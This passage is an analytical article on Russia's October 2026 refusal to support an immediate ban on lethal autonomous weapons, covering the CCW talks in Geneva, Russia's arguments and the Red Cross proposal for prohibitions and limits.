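# Russia's October 2026 refusal to support an immediate ban on autonomous weapons

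## What Russia said in October 2026, and the talks it was speaking about

On 19 October 2026 Oleg Postnikov, director of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Department for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control, told the Moscow news agency Interfax (*Олег Постников*, 2026) that Russia does not support the states pressing for an immediate ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems ("autonomous weapons"). Once someone has activated them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty among 128 states, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules for such weapons. They did not agree on a mandate for a binding treaty.

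### The interview

The agency released its material in three steps that morning. Interfax's *Россия не поддерживает немедленный запрет на автономное оружие* (2026), a news item published at 08:49, opened with the ban. Interfax's *МИД РФ считает, что переговоры о "военном" ИИ должны учитывать оборонные интересы* (2026) followed at 09:01 and covered military AI and states' defence interests. The full interview appeared at 10:00, under a headline against painting military AI in too dark colours. Some newsrooms had already published their own stories by then, based only on the first item.

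That first item left out the question that Postnikov was answering. Interfax had asked which measures Russia considers most effective for regulating the use of AI in the military field, which includes planning software and intelligence analysis as well as weapons. Postnikov replied that the subject was fairly new to governments, and that they first had to study how existing law applies and agree on terms, including the definition of "artificial intelligence". Until they had done so, he said, there was no point in discussing further regulation. The press picked up his next sentence. "In this connection, we do not support the efforts of radically minded states," Postnikov said, meaning those that "advocate an immediate ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". He named no country, and added only that such states, as a rule, have no serious work of their own in the field.

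With the words "in this connection", Postnikov moved from military AI, a broad and recent subject, to autonomous weapons, a narrower one that diplomats have discussed in Geneva since 2014. Readers who see only that sentence will not notice the shift, but those who read the whole answer may wonder whether the newness of military AI is much of a reason to wait on autonomous weapons.

Postnikov's answer to the interview's opening question, which was about autonomous weapons themselves, goes further than the sentence about a ban. He said that international law, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), already applies in full to these weapons, and that "as of today we do not see convincing grounds" for additional restrictions on them. Such restrictions could include milder rules than a ban, such as requiring that an operator be able to call off an attack or limiting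 how long a weapon may search for targets. He was rejecting these too, at least for now, so the word "immediate" was not an offer to accept a slower ban or a milder rule.

In the same answer, however, Postnikov spoke warmly of the talks. The CCW has a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) that discusses autonomous weapons, and it had adopted a report in Geneva at the start of September. Postnikov called the report a significant step forward and said that it took full account of Russian priorities. It contained the first working definition of autonomous weapons that the group had agreed on. Interfax noted that the report is not a legally binding treaty. Postnikov wanted the work, which he called "dialogue", to continue inside the CCW during its next review cycle, from 2027 to 2031, but he did not say that it should lead to a rule.

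News reports omitted or altered much of this. The headline of Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026), posted at 09:02, translates as "Russia did not support a ban on weapons with AI", and the word "immediate" appears only below it. "Weapons with AI" is also a far wider class than autonomous weapons, since a missile may use image recognition while a person still picks the target. On state television's website, the line under the headline of Vesti.ru's *В МИД России прокомментировали возможность запрета боевых систем с ИИ* (2026) also leaves out "immediate", describing Russia as seeing no grounds for a ban, "like the US". The state-funded network RT's *МИД* (2026) kept "immediate" but combined two answers, so that Postnikov appeared to find no grounds for an immediate ban, when his remark about grounds had concerned any new restriction. *Россия не поддержала запрет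 на автономное оружие с ИИ* (2026), from the smaller site Infox.ru, changed "radically minded" states to "radical" ones and put "instant ban" in quotation marks, though Postnikov had not used the phrase.

Postnikov did compare Russia with the United States, but he described their positions differently. He told Interfax that Washington "categorically rejects any restrictions and bans" on the use of such weapons and opposes discussing military AI at the United Nations. He added that the expert group seemed to be almost the only international format that still interested the Americans. He was more guarded about Russia, saying that it saw no convincing grounds today. Interfax's opening sentence obscured this difference by linking the two governments with the word "likewise".

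The shorter headlines misreport the sentence by leaving out its qualifier about timing and Russia's wish to keep the talks going. They are still roughly right about Russian policy in October 2026, because a government that sees no grounds for any new restriction will not vote for a ban.

### The statement of 16 November

Russia had still not published an official position on the morning the conference opened, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), which summarises the news agency's reporting. An interview with a news agency presumably did not count as an official position. Most of the 128 states parties favoured opening negotiations on a legally binding instrument, but Reuters's diplomatic sources expected Russia to resist. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported the same forecast in English.

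Postnikov's deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, confirmed this that afternoon. He said in a statement that appeared in RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026) that "at the moment Russia does not share the view that the time has come" for restrictive or prohibitive measures on top of existing international law. Russia holds that existing rules apply in full to autonomous weapons and need no modernising or adapting. Vorontsov proposed building on what the talks had already achieved and concentrating on the points where the parties still differed. He hoped they would agree on a new "balanced" mandate for the expert group that took account of all parties' positions.

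Russia's position had changed very little four weeks later, in the November statement. That statement left out the radically minded states and the word "immediate". Its wording covered both bans and lesser limits, which makes it the clearer of the two. Both officials referred to the present moment. RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026) described new limits as "premature" in Russia's view. This is a fair paraphrase of the sentence about time, but it fits less well with the claim that the law needs no adapting, which is not limited to the present.

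Neither official said what would make the time right. Postnikov came closest in October, when he described preparatory work on law and terminology without which he thought it impossible to discuss regulation. Completing that work would meet Russia's requirement for a discussion, but Russia could still refuse if its view of the law remains as Vorontsov described it.

The policy is also old, and its tone has changed more than its substance. When the expert group first met, in November 2017, Russia declared that it would not follow any international rules on these weapons, whether a ban, a moratorium or something milder, according to a press digest, OODA Loop's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017). Nine months later, The Moscow Times' *Russia opposes killer robot ban media reports* (2018) relayed a Kommersant story, based on Foreign Ministry sources, that Russia would oppose the 26 countries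 then seeking a ban. Russia's manner was softer in 2026. It joined the other parties in adopting a report that included a definition, and its officials spoke of "today" and "the moment", but it still declined to accept new binding limits for now.

### What an autonomous weapon is

Interfax explained autonomous weapons as military systems in which AI lets a machine choose and hit targets without human involvement. That explanation is adequate, but many definitions do not require AI, since a simple sensor and a fixed rule can also select and hit targets. A human is also always involved, because someone has to decide to switch the weapon on and send it out. That person does not decide which particular object the weapon will strike or exactly when.

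A simple example is a drone that attacks radars, such as the Israeli Harpy, which was designed several decades ago. The crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles there while its receiver picks up radio emissions and its software compares them with a stored list of radar types. When it finds a match, it dives on the source and explodes. The crew chose the area and the type of target but not the particular radar, and they may not know if a bus has stopped next to it.

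An ordinary attack drone, with a pilot who watches the video and steers until impact, falls outside the term. Other cases are harder to classify. A pilot might mark a truck on the screen, then lose the radio link to jamming, leaving onboard software to fly the last kilometre by keeping the truck in the middle of the picture. A person selected that target, so on most readings the drone is a guided weapon, not an autonomous one. But if the truck passes under some trees and the software locks on to the next vehicle that resembles it, the same drone with the same software attacks something that no person selected, and so falls within the term.

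Cases like this are why the definition took so long, and why states can agree that autonomous weapons need discussion but disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. They also explain the attention to human control, which means the judgement people exercise over a weapon's use and their power to intervene. Some governments want a rule requiring a certain amount of human control, while others doubt that a rule could specify how much.

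### The convention and the consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in Geneva on 10 October 1980 to deal with weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or that strike civilians and combatants without distinction. Russians usually call it the convention on "inhumane" weapons. The main text contains few prohibitions. The rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which are separate agreements attached to the convention. Two prohibit weapons outright and three restrict their use, according to Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026). The prohibitions cover lasers designed to blind and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. The other protocols cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and unexploded munitions left after a war. Negotiators who want binding rules on autonomous weapons within the CCW generally have a sixth protocol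 in mind.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia, like any other party, could decline a sixth protocol and not be bound by it. This makes the second feature of the CCW more important than it first appears.

The parties decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes only if no state party objects. If 127 governments wanted to give the expert group a mandate to negotiate a treaty and one delegation objected, the group would not get the mandate. A government that dislikes a text can still let it through by staying silent. But because delegations know that any party can block a decision, the rule has most of its effect during drafting, when they remove phrases that somebody has said they will not accept. The mandate acceptable to all that Vorontsov hoped for is therefore the only kind the CCW can produce.

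Consensus therefore protects a state from unwanted duties and also gives it a say over whether the other parties can write a protocol in this forum, even if it would never join one. The other parties could try the UN General Assembly in New York, which decides by vote and gives no member a veto. In an earlier statement, the Russian Foreign Ministry objected to one such initiative as an attempt to open a parallel track in New York, and called the CCW "the only optimal" platform for the subject. It said the expert group brings together all the key states actively researching the technology. This is a serious consideration, since rules written without the countries that build the weapons may not cover many weapons. Keeping the talks in the CCW also preserves Russia's power to object.

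In the October interview, Postnikov named the expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission as suitable forums for military AI. The commission meets in New York, but it too works by consensus, and it can only make recommendations. Speaking for Russia at the commission's April session, Vorontsov (2026), in *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, said that new military technology could help armies observe the law of war better and could also create additional risks.

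### From the first talks to November 2026

The CCW parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2014, in informal meetings where diplomats heard from engineers, lawyers and soldiers. They created the expert group in 2016 at their Fifth Review Conference, one of the larger meetings they normally hold every five years. Despite its name, the group is open to every state party, and its speakers represent their governments. Russia ruled out a ban, a moratorium and regulation at the group's first session, in November 2017.

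In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, kept the expert group going without asking it to negotiate a treaty.

In 2026 the group was working under a mandate from November 2023, when the parties instructed it to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That phrase allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted only guidelines to approve the same instruction, and it postponed the argument between them for three years. From 2024 the group's chair circulated drafts of the elements, known as the rolling text, and revised them after each round of comments. The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and ended with the report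 that Postnikov praised.

The group's mandate was due to expire that year, as Lenta.ru noted, so the parties returned to the postponed argument at the Seventh Review Conference in November. They had to decide whether the group would continue and, if so, whether it would work towards a legally binding instrument or something less. Any one of the 128 parties could block either decision.

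## Russia's case against new restrictions

Postnikov and Vorontsov each gave their reasons in a few sentences. A nine-page paper that the Russian Federation (2026) submitted in June for UN consultations on military AI gives a fuller version. Much of it repeats what Russian diplomats had written since 2017 in working papers for the expert group and submissions to the UN Secretary-General. Some of Russia's arguments would rule out any new restriction, while others would only delay one or limit what it could contain.

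### Existing law

Russia's case starts from international humanitarian law, which binds armies whatever weapons they use. Commanders must aim at military targets, must not attack when they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions before attacking. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, Russia applied these duties to autonomous weapons and added that the person planning an operation must decide whether and how to use them.

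Weapons also undergo a legal check before they reach the army. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that is developing or buying a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Russia points out that the article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the result. Russia is willing to exchange experience voluntarily but sees no need for a common procedure.

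Russia argues that a new treaty would add nothing by forbidding attacks that existing law already forbids. In its view, existing law already bars a commander from sending a radar-hunting drone over a city while knowing that its receiver cannot tell an air-defence radar from the one at the civilian airport.

Most governments, including those that want a treaty, agree that existing law applies, so Russia needs the stronger claim that existing law is enough. It made that claim in a 2021 working paper, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*: "We consider the existing legal regulation to be sufficient." In the same paper, Russia also opposed both a legally binding instrument and a moratorium. The claim is the only part of Russia's case that, if accepted, would count against every new rule, no matter when it was proposed or how well its terms were defined.

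Supporters of a treaty often appeal to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", an old formula in humanitarian law that protects people in cases no treaty covers. Since 2021 Russia has replied, in almost the same words, that these principles cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. Read literally, this still allows them to count as one reason among several. By June 2026 Russia's position had hardened, and its diplomats considered it "counterproductive" to bring ethics or human rights law into the discussion at all.

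Russia also argues that autonomy can spare civilians. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) gives the example of guided and unguided bombs aimed at the same target. Russia's 2024 submission lists what can go wrong with a human operator: mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes", a phrase Russia repeated a year later. The last item is odd, since a soldier's ethics may also prevent a crime. Still, if some of these weapons really are more accurate, banning them would lead to more deaths. A rule could avoid this by permitting the accurate ones and prohibiting the rest. Russia objects to sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" according to states' political preferences, but that objection does not apply to a rule based on accuracy, which is hardly a political preference.

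### People and machines

Interfax asked Postnikov whether Moscow shared the fears of American companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft that AI could get out of control. He acknowledged risks but said that effective ways of containing them already existed. He stressed that the requirements of humanitarian law "apply to people, not to weapons systems". According to Russia's written submissions, the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for that use and needs to know how the weapon works, while developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions.

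If Russia is right about this, somebody can always be held to account when a machine kills the wrong person, which is a serious reply to the worry that nobody would be to blame. But it is a weak argument against new rules, because those can bind people too. A rule could, for example, forbid commanders to release such a weapon over a town or for longer than an hour.

Russia even recommends measures of this sort. Its list of ways to keep human control includes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's use, as well as timely intervention and deactivation. In 2021 it wrote that such limits could make autonomous weapons more predictable and help armies obey the law. A treaty of the milder kind would contain much the same measures, but Russia wants each state to choose its own "specific forms and methods" of control. It also considers "meaningful human control",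 the phrase that many treaty supporters prefer, to have no relation to law.

The list is also looser than its title suggests. It includes reliability, supervision of the factory and the disposal of components, and a government could adopt all of these without giving anyone a say in a particular attack. But Russia adds that a weapon's control system should allow a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to intervene, up to switching the weapon off. That wording could allow a second machine, rather than a person, to supervise the weapon.

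Russia argued to the Secretary-General in 2025 that national rules are sufficient, saying that its armed forces had adopted a "concept" for developing and using AI weapons in 2022 and that they strictly observe humanitarian law. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, disputes the claim about humanitarian law in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), citing Russian drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine.

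### Terms and analysis first

Russia's demand for preparatory work is a demand for delay, but it has some merit. If delegations cannot agree whether a ship's automatic anti-missile gun counts as an autonomous weapon, they cannot tell how a prohibition would affect their navies. Russia therefore said in June that it was premature to start discussing restrictions before there was a "consensual 'basic language'", including a definition of AI.

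If states must agree on definitions before they agree on rules, any government can delay the rules for as long as it wishes by withholding its consent. This requirement gives no reason to refuse rules once the definitions exist. The case for waiting is also weaker for autonomous weapons, because the expert group now has a working definition of them and a rule on them may not need to define AI at all.

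The other half of the preparatory work, analysing how existing law applies, creates a difficulty for Russia's own case. Russia wrote in June that states should still establish a "unified and clear understanding" of how they carry out the law on military AI in practice, and that this understanding is a precondition for fulfilling their obligations. If they lack it now, armies may not know exactly what the law requires, and it is harder to argue that existing law is enough. A protocol could put this understanding in writing, but Russia prefers recommendations, guiding principles and voluntary exchanges, which would clarify the law without adding duties. A state could accept everything Russia says about the reach of existing law and still want the clarification to be binding.

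### Defence interests, innovation and the choice of forum

Postnikov told Interfax that work on military AI must rest on equality and mutual respect and take account of "the legitimate defence interests of all states". In the working papers the same idea appears as a "reasonable balance" between those interests and humanitarian concerns. Seeking a balance is uncontroversial in weapons treaties, and the existing CCW protocols are the result of one. The difficulty lies in the word "all". If a rule must respect the defence interests of every state, and each state judges its own, then a single government can block any rule by declaring that its defence would suffer, just as it can under the consensus rule.

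Russia's argument about innovation is based on the overlap between civilian and military technology. Software that helps a delivery robot to recognise a pedestrian may help a weapon to recognise a soldier, so a broad ban on developing the weapon could hamper work on the robot. In the June paper Russia extended this argument to poorer countries, which it said must have equal access to AI, and it opposed "discriminatory export control mechanisms". If accepted, the argument is a reason to be wary of rules on research and components. It could rule out a moratorium on "the technologies used to create" autonomous weapons, which Russia opposed in 2021, but it does not apply to most rules on how weapons are used. For example, a limit on how long a drone may search for a target over a town would not affect a company that makes delivery robots.

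Russia would keep autonomous weapons with the CCW's expert group and have the UN Disarmament Commission take up the aspects of military AI that other bodies do not cover. Its reasons for going no further are practical. In June it argued that the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, had been stuck for years and that a new item would make matters worse. It also objected that a new working group open to all UN members would cost money when the UN was short of it. Avoiding duplication is a reasonable aim in those circumstances, and accepting it would not prevent states from adopting any particular rule. But the expert group and the Disarmament Commission both work by consensus, so neither could produce a binding rule without Russia's agreement.

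Russia had already opposed work on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, voting against the General Assembly's resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). In a paper for the CCW parties issued the same month as that statement, the Russian Federation (2024) supported only a mandate to discuss the subject. Its submission to the Secretary-General also described the expert group's November 2023 mandate as a "discussion mandate", although the parties had told the group to formulate elements of an instrument.

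### What changed after 2017

Russia's first paper for the expert group, in November 2017, called the "lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion, according to the defence news site Defense One, and argued that preventive limits on weapons nobody had built were unjustified. Russia no longer makes this argument. The paper also warned against restricting technologies that were "the future of humankind". Five months later Russia complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". It wanted highly automated existing systems, including drones, left out of the talks, and doubted that anyone could devise criteria for how much human control was significant.

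By 2021 Russia had stopped arguing that autonomous weapons did not exist and was arguing that the law already covered them. Its working paper that year, the bluntest of the series, openly opposed any binding instrument in the expert group. Russia submitted another paper in 2022, listed in the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's archive of the talks as *Application of International law to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

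Russia still cites a March 2024 paper, CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.2, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists as an account of Russia's approaches to autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute article treats the paper and the eleven guiding principles of 2019 as the basis of Russia's current position. According to the legal news service JURIST, Russian delegates cited the paper again at the November 2026 conference to argue that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests and decide by consensus.

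Russia's position in October 2026 repeated language from its earlier submissions to the Secretary-General. In 2024 it saw no "convincing reasons requiring immediate restrictions and bans" on autonomous weapons. In 2025, writing about AI weapons more widely, it saw none "as of now" for "any new restrictions and bans". Postnikov's remarks combined the two formulas, including the reference to the present. His phrase about radically minded states was more colourful, but the Russian delegate had already voiced frustration with governments pressing for prohibitions at the March 2024 session, according to campaigners at Reaching Critical Will.

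Russia has consistently maintained its call for a balance with defence interests, its warning about civilian research and its preference for the CCW. Since 2018 it has also maintained that each state should be free to decide how humans control its weapons. Russia has now added the Disarmament Commission as a second forum, although in 2024 it still said that moving the subject of autonomous weapons to any other platform, "including the UN", would be counterproductive. It has also taken part in agreeing a definition, which it had requested since 2018.

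In 2017, Russia gave the absence of working autonomous weapons as the main obstacle to discussing limits. By 2024, it was describing it as "common knowledge" that such weapons can outperform a human operator. It still opposed new limits, which suggests that its opposition never depended on the absence of working weapons.

### The dispute over "responsible" military AI

In the October interview, Postnikov also criticized Western states for promoting a concept of "responsible" military AI. He told Interfax that its criteria are subjective and lack general agreement, and that its purpose is to fix the lead of a narrow group of Western countries by imposing rules that suit them. Russia had already criticized the concept in its 2025 submission. In June 2026 it added that the leading countries would decide whether a state's use of AI was responsible, and by what criteria, keeping "complete freedom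 of action" for themselves while holding back development in countries they considered "undesirable".

This could happen, because states that are ahead in a technology can write standards around what they already do and then refuse to sell components to latecomers who fall short. Russia is also right that "responsible" is not a term of humanitarian law. The question is whether the actual documents favor the leading states in this way.

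The concept has its own series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced a non-binding declaration. Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, and that the United States and China did not. Delegates attributed some of the reluctance to strained relations between Washington and its European allies, according to Waldersee's (2026) Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

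The United States declined to support the document, although a text meant to preserve the leading countries' advantage should have appealed to it. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written just before the meeting, attributes the change to the Trump administration, which in October 2025 had voted against a UN resolution on military AI that Washington used to support. American diplomats objected that such rules would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, arguments that resemble Russia's own.

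*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes REAIM as an initiative of two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea. Other governments signed after the summit, and by July the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45. Most are European, which partly supports Postnikov's description, but the list also includes Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines and Senegal. Four of the signatories (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) were among the seven countries that led the campaign for a binding protocol in November, so they are very unlikely to be using "responsible" AI to avoid binding limits on themselves.

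Russia's complaint was stronger in 2023 and 2024, when the United States endorsed the documents of the first two summits, in The Hague and Seoul. The United States also launched its own political declaration in 2023. Even then, support was not only Western, since China signed the Hague document. By the time Postnikov spoke in October 2026, the United States had been outside the process for months.

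Russia also complains that the summits are "non-inclusive". It was absent from A Coruña, according to Just Security, but it is unclear whether Spain had invited it. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *FAQS* mentions invitations to ministerial delegations from 160 countries without naming Russia. The UN has 193 members, so Spain left out more than thirty of them, and Russia may have been one. If so, its complaint about that summit is fair, because the summit was meant to influence every country. But exclusion cannot fully explain Russia's objection to other forums, because it also opposes a UN working group that would be open to all.

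### How analysts explain the position

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defends the official line in plainer language. At a seminar in April, reported by the PIR Center (2026), a Moscow think tank, he said that AI "is merely a tool" and that responsibility for killing with it "lies solely with humans". In October, after Western newspapers had accused Russia and the United States of weakening the text in Geneva, he told Lenta.ru that the two countries were correcting it by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with humanitarian law. He said that Russians of course value human dignity, but asked how it could be converted into specific treaty provisions. This is a better objection than calling ethics counterproductive, because a drafter could answer it, for instance by proposing a ban on machines that target people.

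Kozyulin has also sounded more worried than the diplomats. In an earlier article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he wrote that autonomous technologies and AI create new military threats and that it is "crucial" to identify them in time. At another PIR Center seminar, he said the first group of such threats centred on the removal of humans from decisions. These views are compatible with opposing a treaty, but they make it harder to treat autonomous weapons as just another tool.

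Foreign specialists disagree about why Russia makes these arguments. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told Defense One in 2017 that it looked incongruous for Russia to say the weapons did not exist while its companies seemed to be "racing to develop them". Samuel Bendett, of the Center for Naval Analyses, thought Russia's position was partly due to uncertainty about how AI would perform in battle. He also linked it to Russia's wider insistence that sovereign nations should be free to choose their own military course.

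Sovereignty explains more of Russia's record than uncertainty does, including the complaint about "responsible" standards and the constant demand for national discretion over human control. Uncertainty was a plausible explanation in 2017, but Russia's position would then be expected to soften as armies gained experience, and it still rejects new limits nine years later. The sovereignty explanation is also compatible with Scharre's suspicion, since a government can want freedom to act both on principle and for military advantage. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, places Russia among the "traditionalists", with the United States and a few others, who hold that the law already binds the people using a weapon and that reviews before purchase are the proper safeguard.

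## The case for prohibitions and binding rules now

Postnikov did not say which governments he considered radical. The most likely candidates are the seven that led the push for a treaty at the November conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted the parties to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. Austria and Brazil have pressed for negotiations since 2018, when they and Chile proposed them. Postnikov's remark that such states have no serious work of their own in the field fits Panama better than Brazil, which has a sizeable arms industry. He may have meant a larger group, but Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding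 instrument, and it would be odd to call that many governments radical.

The seven asked for negotiations to start at once, not for an immediate ban. Even a quick negotiation takes a year, and governments must then ratify the result. Most advocates also do not want to ban all autonomous weapons. The best-known proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation from which the Geneva Conventions originated. The aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones.

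Postnikov's phrase better describes an older demand, the ban that 26 countries were seeking in 2018. It also fits some remarks by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who has called for a global ban and described the weapons as "morally repugnant", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). But when Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed to governments together in August 2026, they did not call for a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

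### The Red Cross's two tiers

Diplomats call the ICRC's proposal a two-tier approach because it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC's definition does not require AI, so it covers even landmines and the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. This is partly why the ICRC needs two tiers, since a total ban would take those guns away from many navies.

The first prohibition covers weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives two likely examples. One is a weapon with machine learning, particularly if its behaviour can change after launch. The other is a swarm whose members react to one another in ways nobody programmed.

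The second prohibition covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would prohibit any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the stored description that sensor readings must match, such as the heat and speed of a certain type of vehicle.

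All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The rules would limit how long a weapon could operate, how large an area it could operate in and how many times it could strike. They would also keep it away from civilians and civilian objects. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

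Under these rules a warship could keep its anti-missile gun, because the gun fires at missiles, usually over empty sea, and the crew can stop it. A drone that hunts air-defence radars could also stay in service if its owner limited the time and area of its search and could predict which signals would trigger it. The owner could not send it over a city, because civilians live there.

Suppose the army then gives that drone a camera and a set of truck shapes, because the enemy is moving troops in ordinary trucks. The limit on targets would rule the drone out, although neither prohibition mentions trucks. A truck is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and the ICRC warns that such a weapon could strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A small drone that searches trenches for human shapes would fall under the second prohibition, however accurate it was. An anti-personnel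 mine, a very crude autonomous weapon that most states have already renounced, would fall under it too.

The ICRC would permit roughly what armies mostly do now. By its account, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mainly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor. Its rule about civilians is still severe, though it gets less attention than the two prohibitions. Applied strictly, it would stop a city's defenders from letting an automatic gun shoot down incoming drones, even if that might save residents. If a person confirmed each shot, the gun would no longer count as an autonomous weapon, but the defenders might then be too slow. Negotiators would probably have to write an exception for air defence.

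### Weapons that target people

The advocates were ready to start negotiating from a text that lacked the rule many of them care about most, a prohibition on weapons that target people. In its August working paper, the ICRC pointed out that the expert group's draft report did not contain this prohibition. The draft also no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, as the chair's rolling text still did in December 2025. The ICRC asked the group to insert both rules, but still called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, which it wanted the parties to hold in 2027.

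Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) makes the same compromise. The campaign insists that states must prohibit weapons that target people, but it was willing to leave that question to the negotiations. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign, similarly said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report the expert group adopted in September did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

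A government that agreed to negotiate in November would therefore be accepting only talks in which others were sure to ask for a ban on weapons that target people. That is much less than the immediate ban Postnikov rejected, although a government opposed to any new rule has reason to refuse the talks as well.

Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC also differ in emphasis. The ICRC presents most of its proposed rules as ways to ensure that armies obey humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots worries that negotiators have focused so much on legal compliance that they play down human control over force as an aim in itself. It also says that if some states refuse to join, those that still value international law must go ahead without them.

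### Whether a machine should choose who dies

In October 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes their call for international law to prohibit "machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". An ICRC expert told reporters this August that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST. Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation". These statements share the idea that killing someone is so grave that a person should have to think about it, and that a machine matching a heat signature to a stored profile does not think.

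The best reply is that soldiers have long killed people without thinking about them individually. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it. The ICRC itself says that a human always makes the decision to attack, even with an autonomous weapon. Advocates can answer that the gunner at least chose which trench to shell and when, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know whom or what it will hit, or when. This difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks with tighter limits on where and how long the weapon can operate.

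The moral argument also fits the proposed rule poorly. The ICRC would allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank, which usually kills the crew. If it is wrong for a machine to choose who dies, that objection applies to the crew much as it does to an infantryman in a trench. The 2023 sentence about machines that take lives would seem to cover both.

The ICRC also argues for treating people differently because they are much harder to classify than tanks. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being badly wounded, while a tank usually remains a military objective. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to talk. The difficulty of classifying people is a better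 basis for a treaty than the moral argument because it explains why the rule should treat infantrymen and tanks differently.

Russia's claim about precision challenges this argument more directly than the others, since a machine does not panic and might tell fighters from bystanders better than a frightened recruit can. The ICRC answers that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", with no better outcomes for civilians. This does not refute the claim, because the number of civilians killed depends heavily on how many strikes commanders order and where, and cruder weapons might have killed more.

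A stronger answer distinguishes choosing a target from hitting it. A drone that looks for trucks may hit every truck it selects, including one carrying refugees. Russia's example, a guided bomb compared with an unguided one, concerns only hitting, because a person has already chosen the target. The ICRC's restrictions would also still let armies use accurate autonomous weapons against tanks and radars. Similarly, after treaties banned blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, states went on developing lasers and mines for use against equipment.

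The harder case is a machine that is better than soldiers at recognising whom it may attack. The ICRC doubts that such a machine is possible, because a person's status depends on context that programmers cannot reduce to numbers. But software has improved so quickly that a permanent ban should not depend on what it fails to recognise today. If such a machine appeared, supporters of the ban would have to rely on the moral argument, or on the ICRC's warning that police forces, armed groups and criminals would also acquire the weapons. The warning is serious because a drone that can find soldiers by sight could probably find protesters too.

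### Who would answer for a mistake

Stanciuc (2026) used the argument about responsibility as the headline of a report on the November conference, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

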